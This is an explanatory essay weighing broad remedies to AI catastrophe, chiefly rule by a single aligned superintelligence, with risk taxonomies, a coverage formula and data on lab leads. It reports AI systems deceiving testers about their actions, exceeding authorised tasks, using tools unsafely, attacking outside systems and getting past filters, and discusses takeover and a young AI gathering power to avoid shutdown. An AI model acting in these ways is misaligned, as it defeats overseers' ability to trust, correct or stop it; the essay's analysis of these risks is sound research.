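# Single measures that could prevent many AI catastrophes at once

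## Six routes to catastrophe, and how to test a single remedy

Many artificial intelligence (AI) scientists think that AI could lead to human extinction or the end of civilisation, but they agree less about how. A terrorist might use an AI system to design a pathogen. An AI more capable than its makers might escape their control, or two states might hand their weapons to automated systems that turn a border incident into a general war. Most work on AI safety deals with one such danger at a time, but a handful of proposals aim to block many of them with one measure: putting a single trustworthy AI in charge of the world, building a limited AI to stand guard, enforcing an international halt to advanced AI development, or destroying the computing infrastructure that AI runs on. All four conflict with the view that safety comes from spreading power and defences among many holders.

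A route to catastrophe is a distinct causal path by which AI could lead to human extinction or the end of civilisation. An AI is aligned if its goals and behaviour match what its designers, or people generally, intend. People dispute whose intentions should count, which matters because an AI aligned with a tyrant would serve the tyrant's aims. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI, which specialists measure in chips or in total arithmetic operations (FLOP).

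### Local and global solutions

Suppose one laboratory finds a method that makes its own AI entirely safe, but a rival firm, a foreign military programme and a thief who copied an earlier model have not adopted it. They can still build or use a dangerous AI.

In *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019) built a classification on this gap. A local solution affects one AI, whose developers might teach it ethics, align it, or "box" it (confine it so that it cannot act on the outside world). A global solution affects every AI that anyone on Earth might create. A local solution can become global only if an international agreement spreads it to everybody else, or if the first AI built on it becomes the only global power, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named a "singleton".

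Turchin and his co-authors sort global solutions into four groups by how many advanced AI systems will exist in the end. The "no AI" group includes legal bans, physical destruction, and limits on a scarce resource that AI development needs. The scarcest they found was chip factories, which numbered around 200 worldwide when they wrote and cost billions of dollars each. Under "one AI", the first superintelligent system, or a guardian AI that many countries build together, prevents anyone from creating another. Under "many AIs", many systems watch one another and together outweigh any single one that turns dangerous, much as an immune system contains a cancerous cell. In the last group, "humans inside AI", people become part of the AI through brain implants or uploads (software copies of human minds), so that no separate agent remains to align.

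Each group has a weakness. A net of many AIs might collapse into war, or shrink until one dictatorial AI remains. A system with humans inside it might produce a stronger AI that no longer needs them, so it too would require some kind of AI police. Turchin and colleagues reject the "no AI" group outright. They consider it unethical because people would forgo AI's benefits, and ineffective because the pressure to build AI is so strong. They prefer local solutions that could spread without force, such as safe AI services sold so widely and cheaply that few people have a reason to build anything else.

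Their own discussion shows a weakness in that preference. A firm that buys a proven alignment method protects itself against its AI running amok, but it could still align the AI with "a dangerous, egoistic goal". Whether a measure is local or global depends on how many AIs it reaches, not on how many kinds of catastrophe it prevents, so even if every developer in the world adopted a method, it could still fail to prevent some kinds.

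### How researchers sort the catastrophes

*Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) sorts several dozen scenarios by the power of the AI and by agency, meaning who or what causes the catastrophe. It distinguishes three levels of power. Narrow AI does one sort of task, perhaps better than any human. Young AI is more capable than most humans but is not yet superintelligent, has begun to improve itself, and must fight for its survival. Mature AI has already taken over the world. The cause may be people who make errors, people who want to kill, owners who gamble for profit, the AI itself, or several parties whose interaction nobody controls. Because power correlates with time, the classification gives a rough idea of how long there is to prepare a defence, as well as who or what to defend against.

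Some of the dangers in the grid don't require superintelligence. A computer virus with some narrow AI in it could write convincing emails, adapt itself to many kinds of hardware and attack power stations, aircraft and factories. Turchin and Denkenberger doubt that such a virus would cause extinction if it struck only one sector, but they worry about many viruses at once, or one that can enter nearly every computerised system. Another danger is a young AI, which has little time because its owners may switch it off and rivals may catch up. An AI with a harmful goal and one with a benevolent goal would therefore behave almost alike at first, both gathering power before doing anything else.

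Turchin and Denkenberger conclude that no single solution can cover all the risks, for two reasons. First, alignment does not address the misuse of narrow AI, which depends mostly on the humans who direct it. A drone that obeys a murderer, for example, has no alignment problem for better training to fix. Second, a ban on AI leaves the world's other dangers in place. Biotechnology may let thousands of people make pathogens, and Turchin and Denkenberger regard superintelligent AI as the best chance of controlling that danger.

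These reasons are stronger than the paper's other argument, which is that the list is long. Several dozen scenarios could all depend on one step, and a measure that removed that step would stop them all. The conclusion also leaves room for a measure that covers most of the risk. Turchin and Denkenberger themselves say that a global control system would probably need some limited form of superintelligence, and they warn that delaying it for decades would let other dangers grow.

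*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) instead sorts the risks by kind of cause. Malicious use is intentional. An AI race is structural, because competition leads firms and armies to deploy unsafe systems even though this serves nobody's interest. Organisational risks are accidents like Chernobyl and the Challenger disaster. Rogue AIs are systems that act outside human control and against their developers' intentions, and the cause is internal to the technology.

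Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, instead classify harms by accountability: whose actions lead to the harm, whether those actors are unified, and whether they act deliberately. They borrow from the fault tree, a diagram safety engineers use to split a failure into branches that together cover every possibility. Their six types are harm for which nobody in particular is responsible, impacts larger than the makers expected, impacts worse than they expected, wilful indifference, weaponisation by criminals, and weaponisation by states. As they point out, a scheme can be exhaustive without being useful. Dividing disasters by whether the day of the month is a prime number would cover every case and teach us nothing. Their scheme is useful because it includes the first type, which an account of one bad AI or one bad actor would miss. Their small example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading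 algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market in minutes, though no company had set out to do so.

A later scheme, in Critch and Tsimerman's *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), covers only events that kill all or almost all humans and sorts them by who, if anyone, intends to kill: nobody, a state, an institution, an individual or an AI. Humanity must prevent all five kinds of event to survive. Critch and Tsimerman call this a tautology, but it is useful because it shows that a single remedy would have to work against all five. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reviews at least nine further schemes, including one that separates sudden, decisive catastrophes from those that accumulate.

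### The six routes

For judging remedies, the useful divisions are those where a measure that works on one side fails on the other. That yields six routes.

1. Misuse by people. Someone uses AI to cause mass death, most plausibly with an engineered disease. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people already have the skill and access to create new pathogens, and expect AI assistants to multiply that number. One willing person may be enough.

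2. Takeover by misaligned AI. A capable AI pursues a goal that its makers did not intend and removes humans as rivals or obstacles. The stock illustration is the "paperclip maximiser", a superintelligence that treats human bodies as raw material for paperclips.

3. Races and wars between states or AIs. Rivals rush, automate their weapons, and escalate faster than people can intervene. The rivals may also be AIs. On the rough assumption that about 100 teams would reach self-improving AI at evenly spaced moments within two years, Turchin and Denkenberger put the typical gap between one and the next at seven days, perhaps too short for the leader to gain a decisive advantage.

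4. Seizure of power by a small group with obedient AI. The AI does as its masters wish, and the masters use it to rule everybody else. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper on the contest to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches humans across the board), treats this as a danger that remains after engineers have solved alignment.

5. Gradual loss of human influence with no single culprit. Firms automate decisions because their competitors do, until an economy of machines trading with machines no longer depends on people or serves them. In the story with which Critch and Russell illustrate it, companies of this kind slowly exhaust farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and by then humans depend on them too much to shut them down.

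6. Failure of a well-meant AI already in charge. Its builders wanted it to do good, and it holds power, but they specified the good wrongly or the system breaks. An AI that measures happiness by counting smiles could fill the universe with printed smiles. A sound one could still halt through a software fault, and everything that depended on it would stop, including the defences against other AIs.

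The list is coarser than a fault tree and may not cover every possibility. Hendrycks and his co-authors count organisational accidents separately, but this list does not, because such accidents contribute to several routes. A careless laboratory may let a thief steal a model (misuse) or release one it does not understand (takeover). Wilful indifference also contributes to several routes.

The routes also differ in their outcomes. Under rule by a small group, or in an economy that has left humans behind, people might survive for a long time without any say in their future. Turchin and Denkenberger count only extinction and the end of civilisation as catastrophes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) adds permanent disempowerment, in which humans lose their influence over the direction of civilisation and any realistic means of regaining it. The wider definition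 is better for comparing remedies, because under the narrower one a measure that saved every life by installing a permanent dictatorship would count as a complete success.

### Measuring coverage

The coverage of a measure is the share of the risk on each route that it removes. Let pᵢ be the probability that route i leads to catastrophe within some fixed period if nobody takes the measure, and cᵢ the share of that probability which the measure removes. Let q be the probability that the measure itself brings about a catastrophe. The risk left on route i is pᵢ(1 − cᵢ), so the chance of getting past that route is one minus that amount. If the routes are independent, the chance of getting past all of them is the product of the six separate chances, and humanity must also survive the remedy. The total risk R is therefore

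R = 1 − (1 − q) × ∏ (1 − pᵢ(1 − cᵢ)),

where ∏ stands for multiplying over the six routes.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of the six routes has a probability of 4%. With no measure, R is 1 − 0.96⁶, or 21.7%. A narrow measure that removes 90% of the risk on one route lowers R to 18.8%, and one that removes all the risk on that route lowers it to 18.5%. A broad measure that halves the risk on all six routes lowers R to 11.4%. These figures assume that the measures add no danger of their own.

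But broad measures tend to add danger. In this example, the broad measure is worse than no measure at all if q exceeds about 11.6%, and worse than the narrow measure if q exceeds about 8.3%. These thresholds depend on the starting estimate. If each route has a probability of 1% instead of 4%, the first threshold drops from 11.6% to about 3%. Two people who agree on everything about a remedy, including how dangerous it is, can therefore disagree about whether to use it because one of them is more pessimistic about the world without it.

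Much also depends on how evenly the risk is spread. Suppose that takeover by misaligned AI has a probability of 15% and each of the other routes 1%. The total is then 19.2%, close to the earlier total. Removing 90% of the takeover risk cuts this to 6.3%, while halving the risk from every route leaves 9.8%, even if the broad measure is perfectly safe. Someone who believes that nearly all the danger comes from misaligned AI therefore has good reason to put alignment first, and the case for a broad measure is strongest for people who think that several routes matter.

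If a measure makes a route worse, its c on that route is negative. Alignment, for example, reduces the chance of takeover by making AI obedient, but obedient AI is also what a small group would need to seize power. This added danger can go into a negative c or into q, but not both. The same rule applies to putting an aligned AI in charge of the world, which creates the conditions for the sixth route, the failure of an AI that already rules. For a ban, q has to include the pandemics or other disasters that AI might have prevented, because the six routes cover only disasters that AI causes.

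A broad measure probably cannot have a q of zero. Critch and Tsimerman observe that whatever prevents the killing of humanity involves a power to prevent it, whether held in one place or in many. A body strong enough to stop every dangerous AI project on Earth could also do much else, and someone may capture or misdirect it.

The formula treats the routes as independent, but they are not. An intense race between companies leaves less money for security and less time for testing, which raises the chances of theft, misuse and loss of control together. In the extreme case, an unrestrained race would be the only source of danger. If there is a 20% chance of such a race, and each route then has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe, each route still has an overall probability of 4%, as in the first example. But catastrophes now happen only in futures with a race, so the totals change.

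| | Independent routes | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Total risk with no measure | 21.7% | 14.8% |
| After removing 90% of one route | 18.8% | 13.6% |
| After halving all six routes | 11.4% | 9.4% |
| After halving the chance of the shared cause | does not apply | 7.4% |
| Highest q at which halving all six still pays | 11.6% | 5.9% |

When the routes share a cause, blocking one of them achieves less, because another often leads to disaster anyway. A broad remedy also has less room to be dangerous. The best option in the right-hand column is to act on the shared cause. Much of the appeal of a single measure comes from the belief that such a cause exists, whether it is the race, the availability of compute, or the existence of superintelligence.

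Correlation between routes lowers the total risk, because any one route is enough to cause disaster, but correlation between safeguards raises it, because disaster happens only if they all fail. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques, each with a 10% chance of failing and each enough to prevent disaster on its own. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, it is 10%, the same as for a single technique. A broad measure that replaces several different safeguards may therefore appear to cover all six routes very well, even though protection on every route now depends on that one measure.

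Sienicki and Sienicki warn against collapsing distinct mechanisms into one universal risk equation, and they decline to give a probability of extinction. Their objection applies only partly to the formula, which keeps a separate probability and coverage for each route. But nobody has measured any of the probabilities, and the coverage of an untried remedy is a matter of judgement. The only comparisons worth trusting are therefore those that still hold when the inputs change a lot.

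A measure's coverage also depends on the period considered. The probabilities in the formula refer to a fixed period, and only a reduction in danger over that whole period counts. *Against racing to AGI* argues that society might prevent the misuse of powerful AI for some years and then suffer it anyway, once the technology, the institutions or the people in charge have changed. Similarly, a ten-year halt that delays a takeover from the 2030s to the 2040s has zero coverage of that route over the century, unless people use the ten years to make AI development safer when it resumes.

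## A world governed by one aligned AI: the argument and how it could come about

The most ambitious proposal for permanently preventing many kinds of AI catastrophe is to have a single aligned superintelligence govern the whole world, with nobody able to challenge its authority.

### What counts as a singleton

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

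A singleton must be able to prevent any threat, which is a very demanding requirement. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilisations were within reach. A state with an enormous economic lead would not be one either if its rivals still had nuclear weapons that could destroy it.

The definition leaves open who or what holds these powers. Bostrom lists a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a friendly superintelligent machine, and an uploaded human mind that has enhanced itself and come to dominate the world. A singleton could also exist without a central institution. If all sufficiently advanced people and cultures came to hold the same basic values, they would together count as the agency. A moral code could have the same effect if it required its followers to favour one another. Once enough people followed the code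 and could check who else did, outsiders would gain by joining, and eventually everyone would follow it.

World government in the ordinary sense is therefore only one kind of singleton. A superintelligent machine might need no ministries and might be almost undetectable in daily life. It could enforce a few background conditions, such as security, and leave people to pursue their own aims, as a liberal state does. Bostrom warns against assuming that it would have the usual faults of large bureaucracies, such as rigidity and a tendency to expand their powers, though he allows that some singletons would.

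All singletons can solve global coordination problems, in which each party acts in its own interest and together they produce a result that they would all rather avoid. Bostrom names four that may matter especially for humanity's future:

- Arms races, which could end in enormous destruction or extinction and are costly even when no war follows.
- A race to colonise space, in which competing settlers burn up the resources that everyone might have shared. The economist Robin Hanson built a model that predicts this outcome if no singleton exists.
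- Extreme inequality, in which one state, elite or individual gains a decisive technological lead and uses it to harm or dispossess everybody else.
- Evolution in a terrible direction, because competition does not always reward traits that people value. A singleton could change which traits succeed.

### The argument, step by step

Bostrom's note is about singletons in general. The case for making an aligned AI the singleton adds some claims about AI:

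1. Many routes to catastrophe stay open because nobody can stop the last actor who races, cheats or misuses AI.
2. A singleton could stop that actor.
3. An aligned superintelligence could become a singleton and remain one.
4. It would use its position well.

Many people who expect superintelligence hold a short version of this argument. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper by the research organisation Forethought, describes it as the view that humanity either fails to align AI and permanently loses power, or succeeds and uses the AI to solve all its other problems. Forethought rejects this view and argues for preparing for a wider range of challenges. The short version skips a step in the full argument, where an aligned AI has to gain power over everyone else before it can solve everyone's problems.

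If each AI project carries some risk of catastrophe, the chance of survival falls exponentially until something ends the period of risk, as Dewey (2015) points out in *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff*. Suppose each project has an independent 1% chance of ending in disaster. The chance of surviving n projects is then 0.99ⁿ, which is about 90% after ten projects, 37% after a hundred and almost zero after a thousand. If the risk is cut to 0.1% per project, the chance of survival still falls to about 37%, but after a thousand projects instead of a hundred.

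The decline levels off if the risk per project falls fast enough. If the first project carries a 1% risk and each later one carries half the risk of the one before, the total never exceeds 2%, however many projects follow. In principle, this could happen without any ruler if everyone adopted better safety methods. But Dewey warns that many projects may be unable or unwilling to invest enough to control a powerful AI, and the most careless of them would then keep the risk high. The same problem applies to misuse, since greater caution by others does not make a terrorist with a pathogen any less dangerous.

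Almost by definition, a singleton could stop the last actor, since an agency that could not stop a threatening project would not be a singleton. But it might not use that ability, and Bostrom says that singletons could be good, bad or neutral. Something less than a singleton might also be enough. The argument therefore depends mostly on whether an aligned AI could become a singleton and what it would then do.

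### What it would cover

A well-run singleton would help most against misuse, races and wars. It could watch laboratories and data centres closely enough to catch a single person making a pathogen, though it would also have to watch a great many innocent people. It could also end wars between states by removing their ability to threaten one another.

A world governed by one aligned AI would only partly protect against takeover by misaligned AI. The ruling AI could stop every later AI from escaping control, but it could not protect people from a hidden flaw in itself, and it would offer no protection until someone built it.

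A singleton could either prevent a small group from seizing power or bring that about, depending on who sets it up. Bostrom argues that a singleton created in advance could keep a state or an elite from exploiting a decisive technological lead, and could share the benefits more fairly. He also notes that the privileged group might form the singleton itself.

A ruling AI could counter the gradual loss of human influence by restraining the competition that pushes firms to automate people out of their decisions. But people who cannot overrule the AI have also lost their influence, and much faster. If permanent disempowerment counts as a catastrophe, whether a ruling AI would prevent it depends on whether people keep a real say. Bostrom allows for this, since the inhabitants of a singleton or their elected representatives could decide its goals.

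The singleton offers no protection against the failure of a well-meant AI in charge.

Suppose again that every route carries an invented risk of 4%, and that the singleton removes 90% of the risk from misuse, takeover, war and gradual loss of influence, but none from the other two routes. The formula for total risk then gives 9.3% instead of 21.7%, which is also lower than the 11.4% that comes from halving the risk on all six routes. But total risk would rise above 21.7% if the singleton had more than a 13.7% chance of causing a catastrophe itself, whether through a war on the way to power, a tyrant who controls it or a fault in the AI.

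### Could one AI get far enough ahead?

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a "decisive strategic advantage" as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. Whether any project gains one depends heavily on the speed of the takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or longer. In a fast takeoff, a project a few weeks ahead could finish before its nearest rival begins. A slow takeoff gives rivals time to copy the leader's methods, steal them or develop their own.

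Dewey finds four kinds of strategy that could plausibly end the period of risk, and three of them depend on an advantage of this sort. One is a sovereign AI, a superintelligence that acts independently across the world. Another is a project whose human members use a powerful AI to stop everyone else, and a third relies on some other decisive technology. The fourth, international coordination, does not need a dominant project. Dewey adds that any strategy has to survive the involvement of governments, which might nationalise, regulate or restrict the projects. A year earlier, in slides titled *What could we do about intelligence explosion?* (2014), he had listed a "controlled, humane-valued explosion" and extreme surveillance as radical solutions. He thought a complete solution was probably too hard to plan and carry out at that time because people knew too little.

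Turchin and colleagues report that Dewey also distinguished between a proactive and a reactive first AI. A proactive AI prevents other AIs from coming into existence, by pre-emptive war if necessary. A reactive AI lets them exist and limits the danger only when one of them takes off. The reactive kind would need less force at the start, but it would have to remain stronger than every rival it tolerated.

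Turchin and colleagues list several ways an AI might turn a technical lead into power. A system of about human level might be enough, even without improving itself, if it were very good at designing weapons or planning strategy. Even a narrow program that calculates nuclear war scenarios could show an existing nuclear power how to strike with little chance of retaliation. In a scenario from the physicist Max Tegmark, the first AI earns money, then consolidates its power by rigging elections or staging coups. Keeping power might be easier than winning it. Bostrom thinks a singleton could last forever if surveillance and other security technologies let it prevent challenges from within.

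The leads measured so far have been short. Epoch AI, a research institute, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines measures of what language models can do into one score. OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top place for about a year after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. By June 2026 the lead had changed hands 17 times. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The median lead was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

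The top scores are also close. In Epoch's table, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026, scores 161.3, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June, scores 161.0. The uncertainty range around each score is more than ten points wide, so some changes in the lead may be noise.

Groups outside the leading American companies are only months behind. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. It also reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. If every American AI company merged tomorrow, the combined project would probably start with a lead of well under a year over China. Models only a few months behind its own would already be running on computers it did not control.

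But the index may understate the lead that matters. The seven weeks apply to models, and a company can replace its own best model with a better one, as OpenAI did when it followed GPT-5.4 Pro with GPT-5.5 Pro. Companies also use some models before releasing them. For example, Anthropic's partners used Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix software vulnerabilities before its public release. In June 2026, 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The timing does not prove that AI found them, but a few months' lead in one skill could plausibly matter a great deal even if overall scores are nearly level.

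### Could AI research widen a small lead?

A short lead could also become decisive if AI greatly speeds up AI research. Suppose a follower reaches every stage exactly seven weeks after the leader. If capability, by some suitable measure, doubles once a year, the leader is always about 10% ahead. If it doubles every seven weeks, the leader is twice as capable as the follower, and if it doubles every week, 128 times as capable.

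Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model this feedback. They ask when it would become self-sustaining, meaning that AI progress would keep accelerating even if outside inputs such as human researchers and training compute stopped growing. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency) > 1.

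Algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less compute to reach the same capability, has roughly tripled each year. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that research effort has too, so they set the return to research at 1. In Epoch's data, the response of capability to efficiency is about 6.5. For the product of all three quantities to exceed 1, the third must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one extra point on the Epoch index has to make AI research at least 15% more productive. From the speed-ups that AI engineers report, they estimate that the real figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, which makes the product about 0.6.

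These numbers suggest the feedback is not yet self-sustaining, but they are rough and changing. AI companies publish almost nothing about how they divide their research spending. Reported productivity gains range from 1.4 times in a survey of technical workers to about four times in Anthropic's own account of Mythos Preview, and nobody is sure how to interpret them. Cunningham and colleagues see ample evidence that the 9% figure has been rising and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

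An acceleration might also end early or stay narrow. If AI improves only some of the algorithms that training depends on, the others soon limit overall progress, which slows after what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. AI might also improve quickly at tasks whose results are easy to check, such as making code run faster, while its broader abilities improve more slowly. A would-be singleton needs many of those broader abilities because it has to deal with armies, governments and industries.

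Even a strong acceleration would not necessarily widen anyone's lead. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) extends a similar model to several research groups and finds that the improvements they share can make the whole field self-amplifying even if no single group is. Rivals then speed up together, and sharing may shorten the seven weeks in the example above. The feedback favours a singleton most if the leader can keep its discoveries to itself. Chinese and open-weight models lag only a little behind, which suggests that this is hard at present, though a company that used its best models only internally might manage it for longer.

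A lead could become permanent without any explosion in AI capabilities. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, simulates two competing economies under thousands of assumptions. In some runs, imitation and slow investment even out an early lead, but in others a modest lead grows into extreme dominance because wide use of AI produces both the experience to improve it and the money for more hardware. The report assumes that AI can perfectly replace human labour and that its makers can deploy it reliably, and these assumptions favour whoever is ahead. Even an economically dominant power would not be a singleton if a much poorer rival had nuclear weapons.

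On current evidence, no developer is close to a decisive strategic advantage. But the leading developer could gain one quickly if AI sped up AI research much more than it does now and the developer kept the results private. The short leads of the past two years are therefore only weak evidence about what would happen in that case.

### Would it use the position well?

A ruling AI would have to do what its makers intend, and its makers would have to intend the right thing. Current AI systems provide evidence mainly about the first requirement.

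In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the company's own testing showed more deceptive behaviour than in the model's predecessor. In some tests, Astra did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking first. It sometimes used external tools even when this could be unsafe, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. None of these accounts gives a rate, so it is hard to tell how often Astra misbehaved.

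NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports, alongside the failures, that Astra had become less prone to "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes hard. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, spoke of a trade-off. The same trade-off would be much more serious in an AI that governed the world. It would have to persist through obstacles to govern at all, but if it pushed through every one, it might treat its own limits as obstacles too.

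Other OpenAI systems exceeded their limits before release. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that hundreds of the company's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity exercise in the summer of 2026. Investigators later found similar unauthorised methods aimed at United Nations and Australian government systems. OpenAI also paused training of its most advanced models after an agent got past its internet filters and used a public chatbot.

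This doesn't show that a superintelligence would disobey. These systems are far weaker, their makers trained them for commercial work, and exceeding the scope of a task is much less serious than seizing power. OpenAI's tests also caught the fault, and the company held the model back and plans to train it further. But this worked because people still had the authority to refuse to release the model. By definition, nobody has that authority over a singleton, so its makers would have to find every serious fault in advance. Astra's record offers little reassurance that they could, since the model became more capable and less reliable at keeping to its limits in the same round of development.

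A defender of rule by AI might reply that obedience is the wrong test, because the ruler should act on good values and sometimes refuse its makers' orders. That would justify some disobedience but not deception. People can check an AI's values only by learning what it has done and why, and Astra became worse at reporting both.

### Would the attempt make the race worse?

If the first aligned AI gets to rule the world, every major power has a reason to build it first and to stop anyone else who might succeed. This objection leads Turchin and colleagues to look for other solutions. If an AI built in the United States prevented China from building its own, that could be an act of war under international law. A state that expected this might launch a nuclear strike before the AI was finished. They cite the strategist Herman Kahn's remark that a doomsday bomb, a device able to kill all of humanity,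 might provoke other states even more than a nuclear attack would.

Secrecy would not help much. Intelligence services may notice even the intention to build such an AI, and the authorities could classify the AI as a cyberweapon. Researchers might then be unable to publish any AI safety theory that relied on the plan, even though safety theory helps most when every developer can read it.

Sytsma's simulations give rivals another reason to act early. In them, the lagging economy gains far more from intervening while the gap is small, and intervention generally fails once an intelligence explosion is under way. A government that believed these results would be unlikely to wait for proof that it was losing.

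Short leads also weaken one of the main arguments for a concentrated effort. Turchin and colleagues suggest that a project like the Manhattan Project could get years ahead of its competitors and use the time to make its AI safe. A project with a lead of only seven weeks could use that time to work on safety or to stay ahead, but probably not both.

The earlier calculation assumed that the attempt to create a singleton succeeds. If an attempt adds the same danger whether it succeeds or fails, the highest acceptable danger falls from 13.7% to 7.3% when half of all attempts succeed, and to 3.1% when one in five succeeds. When several powers try at once, each attempt adds danger, but at most one can succeed.

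Supporters can answer that a singleton need not come about by conquest. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form one. He points to the long trend from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international organisations. Better surveillance and lie detection might continue the trend, while cryptography might work against it, at least where a singleton relies on strong central control. A disaster could also increase support for a singleton, as the world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. But neither body ever had the power to prevent threats to itself or to control its members' territory, so these examples show that catastrophe can produce cooperation, but not that it can produce a singleton.

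Turchin and colleagues describe peaceful routes that rely on AI. Many countries could build the first powerful AI together, as they built the particle physics laboratory CERN. Separate AIs might find cooperation so effective that they merge. A superintelligent negotiator might offer deals that benefit every side, and the world could then unite around its services without a military takeover. Only the joint project could begin before superintelligence exists. It would also remove much of the motive for racing, because no member would fear that another would build powerful AI first.

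Convergence on shared values or a common moral code would be gentler still, but it would probably be slow, and the code would spread only if people could reliably tell who was following it. A joint project would instead have to deal with those who stay outside it. Turchin and colleagues suggest peacefully integrating most of the world and forcefully integrating any remaining "rogue states". The danger of war would then depend on which states refused to join and what weapons they had.

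## Objections to rule by one AI: error, abuse and permanence

Even if a singleton, a single aligned AI governing the world, came to power without a war and ruled as its makers intended, it might still fail over the following centuries. It might make a disastrous mistake, serve a few people at everyone else's expense, act on values that later turn out to be wrong, or break down. If it did, nobody outside it would have the power to fix the problem.

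### No outside left to correct mistakes

Bostrom points out that when a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it. People under a bad singleton would lack the protections that limit the damage one bad state can do in a divided world. A state with a ruinous economic system may fall behind its rivals. Other states may invade or intervene, and some of its people may emigrate. Foreign inventions eventually reach it, and its reformers can copy more successful societies.

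Outside pressure has changed states before. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, gives the example of Japan, which almost completely suppressed the use of guns while it was isolated. After an American fleet arrived in 1853, the government rearmed, presumably because it feared conflict with well-equipped foreigners.

Bostrom replies that a good singleton could deliberately keep a variety of societies within itself. If one region taxed land and another taxed income, the AI could learn by comparing the results. But a region that rejected the AI's basic aims could not act on its disagreement as a rival state can, and the AI could end the experiment whenever it chose. Internal diversity therefore protects against poor methods much better than against bad aims.

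A singleton would leave no outside power to correct it. Outside correction has sometimes worked, but it is destructive and unreliable. Nazi Germany fell only after a world war, and invasion is a poor remedy against a state with nuclear weapons.

The risk of an irreversible error compounds over the years, as the risk from successive AI projects does. If the yearly chance is 0.1%, an invented figure, the chance of at least one such error in 1,000 years is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. This assumes that the yearly chance stays constant and that the AI learns nothing in a thousand years. Other assumptions give very different results:

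| Yearly chance of an irreversible error | Total after 100 years | Total after 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% throughout | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.1% at first, halving every century | 9.5% | 18% |
| 0.1% at first, doubling every century | 9.5% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% throughout | 1.0% | 9.5% |

The yearly chance might fall as the AI learns from near misses and repairs its weaknesses, but it might also rise. Turchin and Denkenberger expect a ruling AI to grow more complex, and the number of its possible internal states would grow so quickly that testing would eventually become intractable.

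Whether a singleton with a 63% risk is a bad choice also depends on how dangerous the world would be without one. In the earlier example, the six routes to catastrophe carried a combined risk of 21.7% with no measures in place. If that risk applied to each century, a world without a singleton would have a 91% chance of catastrophe over a thousand years.

### How one set of values could last for millions of years

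Better engineering could make a ruling AI less likely to fail by accident, but it would also make the AI's values harder to change. Lock-in is a state of the world that becomes practically impossible to reverse. Under the definition in *AGI and Lock-in*, some important feature of the long-term future is uncertain before a lock-in, and far fewer outcomes remain likely afterwards. This definition also covers an AI that could change its values at any time but is certain never to want to.

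Finnveden and his co-authors argue that artificial general intelligence would make it possible to preserve almost any set of values for at least millions of years. The first step is to store the values. Later readers of a written constitution have to guess what the founders would have thought about new problems. A digital mind that had learned the founders' views in detail could tell them, for as long as somebody kept a working copy.

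The second step is to prevent the stored values from decaying. If a computer keeps several copies of each piece of data and uses the version that most of them share, an error survives only when most of the copies fail together. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time with three copies, about 0.001% with five, and about once in 80 million cases with nine. More efficient error-correcting codes achieve the same reliability with less storage. Keeping copies in many places also protects the data from earthquakes and fires, so only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

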